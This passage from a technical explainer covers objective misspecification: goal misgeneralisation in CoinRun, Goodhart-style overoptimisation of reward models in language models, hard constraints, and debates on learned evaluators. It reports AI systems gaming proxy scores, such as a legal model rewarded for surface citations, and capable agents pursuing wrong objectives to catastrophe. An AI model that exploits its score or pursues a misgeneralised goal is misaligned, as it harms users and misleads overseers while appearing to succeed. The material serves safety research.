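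A longer horizon can correct this if the stage cost uses the dock's new position. With H = 10, driving east from cell 6 has a planned cost of 10, because the cart spends all ten steps away from the dock. Driving to the dock and leaving only in the plan's last step has a planned cost of 2 + 5 = 7, so the cart goes to the dock. With H = 2, the cart still goes east, because the planned cost is 4 for driving east and 8 for driving to the dock.

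Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a failure in which an agent, in conditions unlike its training, keeps its skills but scores badly because it appears to optimise a different objective. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random fails in capability instead. To tell the two failures apart formally, the researchers compare how likely the behaviour is from an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it is from a policy without one. This worked in a small grid world, but they say it quickly becomes intractable in larger ones.

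Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

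The agent learned a policy and a *critic*, a value function used to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. It gave the highest values to images of the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had also learned different things. In levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 cases.

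For a planner that uses a learned value as its terminal cost, the result about the critic matters most. A planner that optimised this critic would probably stop at the wall, whether or not there was a coin there. Copying the policy instead would change the behaviour but wouldn't restore the intended objective.

Other experiments in the same work show that an agent can also learn a wrong objective that is not a place. An agent trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. After training where keys were scarce, it collected far more keys than it could use when they were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes when the substitutes are easier to recognise than the real goal or provide more frequent feedback.

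Goal misgeneralisation is easier to detect than an omitted cost. A cart waiting at the wrong end adds 1 to the recorded cost at every step, so comparing predicted with realised costs soon reveals the fault. The neighbours' loss never appears in that comparison because it is omitted from the recorded cost.

### Later experiments on goal misgeneralisation

More varied training has repeatedly helped. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a different kind of agent continued learning in the changed levels without reward. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, and a person could pick the right one from example images. This method requires some experience in the new situation and a person who knows the intended goal.

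Rare exceptions in the training data may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. If one level in 1,000 separates the coin from the end wall, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average, so ordinary training only weakly penalises the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising the average reward can produce the wrong goal if such levels are rare enough. Its alternative is to minimise the largest *regret* in any level, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. Regret in the exceptional level can be the full 10 points, however rare the level is. The paper proves that approximately minimising the largest regret is robust to this failure.

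This remedy requires levels where the two goals differ and the reward is correct. An analyst with an operating log can give more weight to the few days when the dock was elsewhere. If the log contains no such days, the method cannot be used.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents trained in over 100 different ways and each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It treats later behaviour as something to predict from training history, and notes that little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes that behaviour.

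### Optimising part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving something out of an objective must eventually do harm. In their model, the world has L attributes that people want more of. A shared resource limits how high they can all be at once, and each has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the optimiser an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases whenever any of those rises.

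Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles in one state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a named attribute, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their own example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The objective names only the first two. Suppose the lowest possible value is 0 and the system starts with low revenue and engagement:

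| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, with a floor of 4 under the last two | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

As the optimiser keeps lowering the cost it was given, the intended cost first falls and then rises above its starting value.

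The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Complete optimisation will end at or below any given level of total benefit, however low, if at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. For this to hold for every incomplete objective of the assumed kind, the feasible states above any given level of benefit must form a closed and bounded set, so that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet this condition, as when each further unit of revenue adds less benefit or uses more of the resource.

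Not every controller meets these conditions. The tank's recorded cost stops improving at level 3, so the controller draws only one unit from the well and does real but limited harm. A controller that sold water without limit would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the optimiser holds every unnamed attribute constant, so each gain in its objective is a real gain, but this requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, people revise the objective at regular intervals to name the attributes that currently give the most benefit per unit of resource. At the start of the example, those are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, they give equal benefit per unit of resource, and people should stop the system. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the optimiser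 wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in.

### Goodhart's law and stopping early

The rise and fall in the table is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically for problems with finitely many states and inputs. The paper describes each policy by how often it uses each input in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then fill a region with flat faces, and every total cost is a linear function on that region.

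If the directions in which the recorded and intended costs fall fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the recorded cost from inside the region lowers both at first. When the path reaches a face of the region, it has to turn and follow that face, and the intended cost may then rise.

Suppose the recorded saving is a + 0.5b and the intended saving is a − 0.3b, with a at most 1 and b at most 2. The directions in which the two savings increase fastest are about 43 degrees apart. Starting from zero, an optimiser that follows the steepest increase in the recorded saving reaches a = 1 and b = 0.5, where the recorded saving is 1.25 and the intended saving is 0.85. Since a can't increase any further, the optimiser then increases b alone. At b = 2, the recorded saving has risen to 2, but the intended saving has fallen to 0.4.

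Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer chooses an upper bound θ on the angle between the two directions, and stops when the recorded saving per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, a θ of 43 degrees gives a threshold of about 0.77. The recorded saving per unit of distance is 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second, so the designer stops at the corner.

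The experiments used small simulated worlds with randomly drawn rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Because the rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs in real plants. The effect was milder for agents that discounted future rewards more heavily. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

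The rule gives no protection if θ is too small and stops earlier than necessary if θ is too large. The angle to the intended cost can't be determined from recorded costs alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with a slower, more expensive measure of the true objective, such as expert judgement.

### Over-optimised reward models

The most detailed measurements come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. Like V̂, a reward model is a function fitted to limited data and then used as an objective.

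Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against them. One method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original language model. The true quality gained was then close to

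d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The first formula is a parabola, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

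For quality to fall, the score must be systematically wrong, for example by rating some rare, bad answers very highly. Random noise alone would not produce the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each point gained in the score brings half a point of true quality on average. The result then falls short of its score, an effect called the optimiser's curse, but on average it is no worse than the start.

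*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates such a case exactly, with five possible answers. Two of them get high scores but are poor and initially rare. Drawing more samples and choosing the one with the highest score at first raises the expected true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68. With still more samples, the chosen answer is nearly always the highest-scoring of the five, which is one of the two poor ones, and the expected true reward falls towards 0.10.

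Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version of best-of-n, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. It shows that stronger selection is better when the reward model is perfect, but only up to an optimal strength when the model has errors.

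The formulas of Gao and colleagues do not say clearly how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address this with a model in which the qualities of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

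σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of M, so 500 times as much data justifies less than twice as much optimisation.

They tested the prediction using a large reward model as the source of truth and smaller reward models of three sizes. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is somewhat uncertain. The bound explains why gains level off but doesn't explain why quality falls, because the score in the accompanying proof is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising such an estimate does no harm on average.

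Sometimes quality doesn't improve even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on a score that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal vocabulary. The score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Updating the reward model during training may help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update made a simple numerical reward model match expert judgements again, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A version that also learned from the experts' written comments was much more robust.

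Two differences matter when applying these results to a controller. The KL divergence limits how far the language model can move, but a solver that minimises V̂ over all admissible plans has no such limit unless the designer adds one. More comparisons help in these experiments because every comparison reflects the true quality, whereas more nights of tank data would not help because the harm to the neighbours is missing from all of them.

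### What hard constraints add

A hard constraint bounds the constrained quantity even if V̂ represents the wrong objective. If the model is right, a cart that heads for the wrong end of the corridor still obeys the speed limit. But the constraint doesn't bound other quantities, so the tank's overflow limit doesn't protect the neighbours.

Constraints are also useful when people know that something matters but not how much. To include the neighbours in the stage cost, an analyst has to know that each unit of water drawn harms them by about 3, but limiting the draw to 0.2 units a night only requires knowing that drawing water harms them. In the recommendation example, setting a minimum of 4 for diversity and well-being raised the final benefit from 14.1 to 19.7, although the objective still ignored both.

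A constraint can lead the optimiser to increase harms that its objective omits. Consider a controller that must supply one unit of water from two wells at the lowest recorded cost. Well A has a recorded cost of 1 per unit and an unrecorded harm of 0.5. Well B has a recorded cost of 1.2 and an unrecorded harm of 3. Without a limit, the controller uses only well A, at an intended cost (recorded cost plus unrecorded harm) of 1.5. If a new rule limits well A to 0.4 units, the controller takes the other 0.6 from well B, and the intended cost more than doubles to 3.12.

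This happens only when the controller has a substitute. If well B did not exist and the controller could supply less, the same rule would reduce the amount drawn. In the geometric example, the path likewise turns towards b because a is limited. Without that limit, the optimiser would keep increasing both quantities in the original proportion, and the intended saving would keep growing.

When the admissible set is small, constraints can limit even harms that nobody has thought of. If the unrecorded harm changes by at most G per unit of movement, and no two admissible outcomes are more than D apart, then no admissible choice can cause more than G·D of additional harm compared with another. In the tank, a limit of 0.2 units a night caps the neighbours' loss at 0.6, whatever V̂ is.

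The argument has two weak points. The bound applies to only one decision, so a hundred nights at 0.6 add up to 60. G may also be very large, because a small movement of the wrong valve can flood a basement. A small admissible set can also exclude harmless savings. If drawing water harmed nobody, the limit would reduce the nightly saving from 1.8 to about 0.4.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument about far more capable systems. They study an agent that knows its environment and optimises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In their model, random behaviour is useless but harmless, as when an untrained humanoid robot falls over and stays there. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent produces catastrophic outcomes for almost any such objective, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information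 about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

Their conclusion depends on a vast range of possible outcomes, which a tank controller with one pump doesn't have. It becomes more relevant as a controller gains more ways to act, because its designers must constrain more quantities to keep the admissible set small.

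### Should a learned evaluator be the objective at all?

Some AI safety researchers think an agent should not search for whatever a learned evaluator rates most highly. Alex Turner argues that such an agent is aligned with the ratings rather than what they are supposed to measure. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the highest-rated plan may be one that exploits an error in the estimate. The tank plan that ends at level 5 is a small example.

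In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner contrasts this with values that guide a search without being its target. A person who values learning uses that value to decide which plans to think about. They don't want to find the plan that they would most overrate, since being misled would leave them knowing less. Turner concludes that such values need not be correct for every conceivable plan, because a reflective agent avoids the plans that would mislead it.

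Critics reply that the process that gives an agent its values may give it slightly wrong ones, which a capable agent will then pursue. It is not obvious that this risk is smaller than the risk of a misled evaluator. The critics also doubt that considering only a few plans makes an agent safe, since its safety also depends heavily on where the plans come from. Others object that optimising a learned evaluator may be the only option when a task offers no good behaviour to copy and too little opportunity for practice.

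Both sides are partly right about constrained controllers. An ordinary solver has no values that could steer it away from a misleading plan, so Turner's criticism applies to it, but his reassurance about reflective agents does not. Comparing only a few plans weakens the optimiser's curse, but if a policy trained on the old corridor proposes all of them, they may all lead to the east end. In the tank with the shared well, a controller that chose among a few familiar plans would still fill to level 3, because the estimates contain no errors that a wider search could exploit.

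Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that learn in a brain-like way, argues that a learned value function can depart from the reward that trained it, because the reward corrects the value only in situations that the agent actually experiences. Such a departure need not be bad. For example, a faulty sensor in a side aisle might report that a cart there has arrived at the dock, so the recorded cost there is 0. If V̂ was learned from runs that never entered the aisle and rates it as far from the dock, the controller stays out, and the faulty reading never enters the training data. V̂ then serves the intended objective better than the recorded cost would.

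The CoinRun critic departed from the reward for the same reason, since every training level had the coin at the end wall, but its departure was harmful. Designers who hope for a helpful departure therefore need a way to influence which kind they get. Byrnes proposes one in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, but writes that he has no strong reason to believe it would succeed or to believe it would fail.
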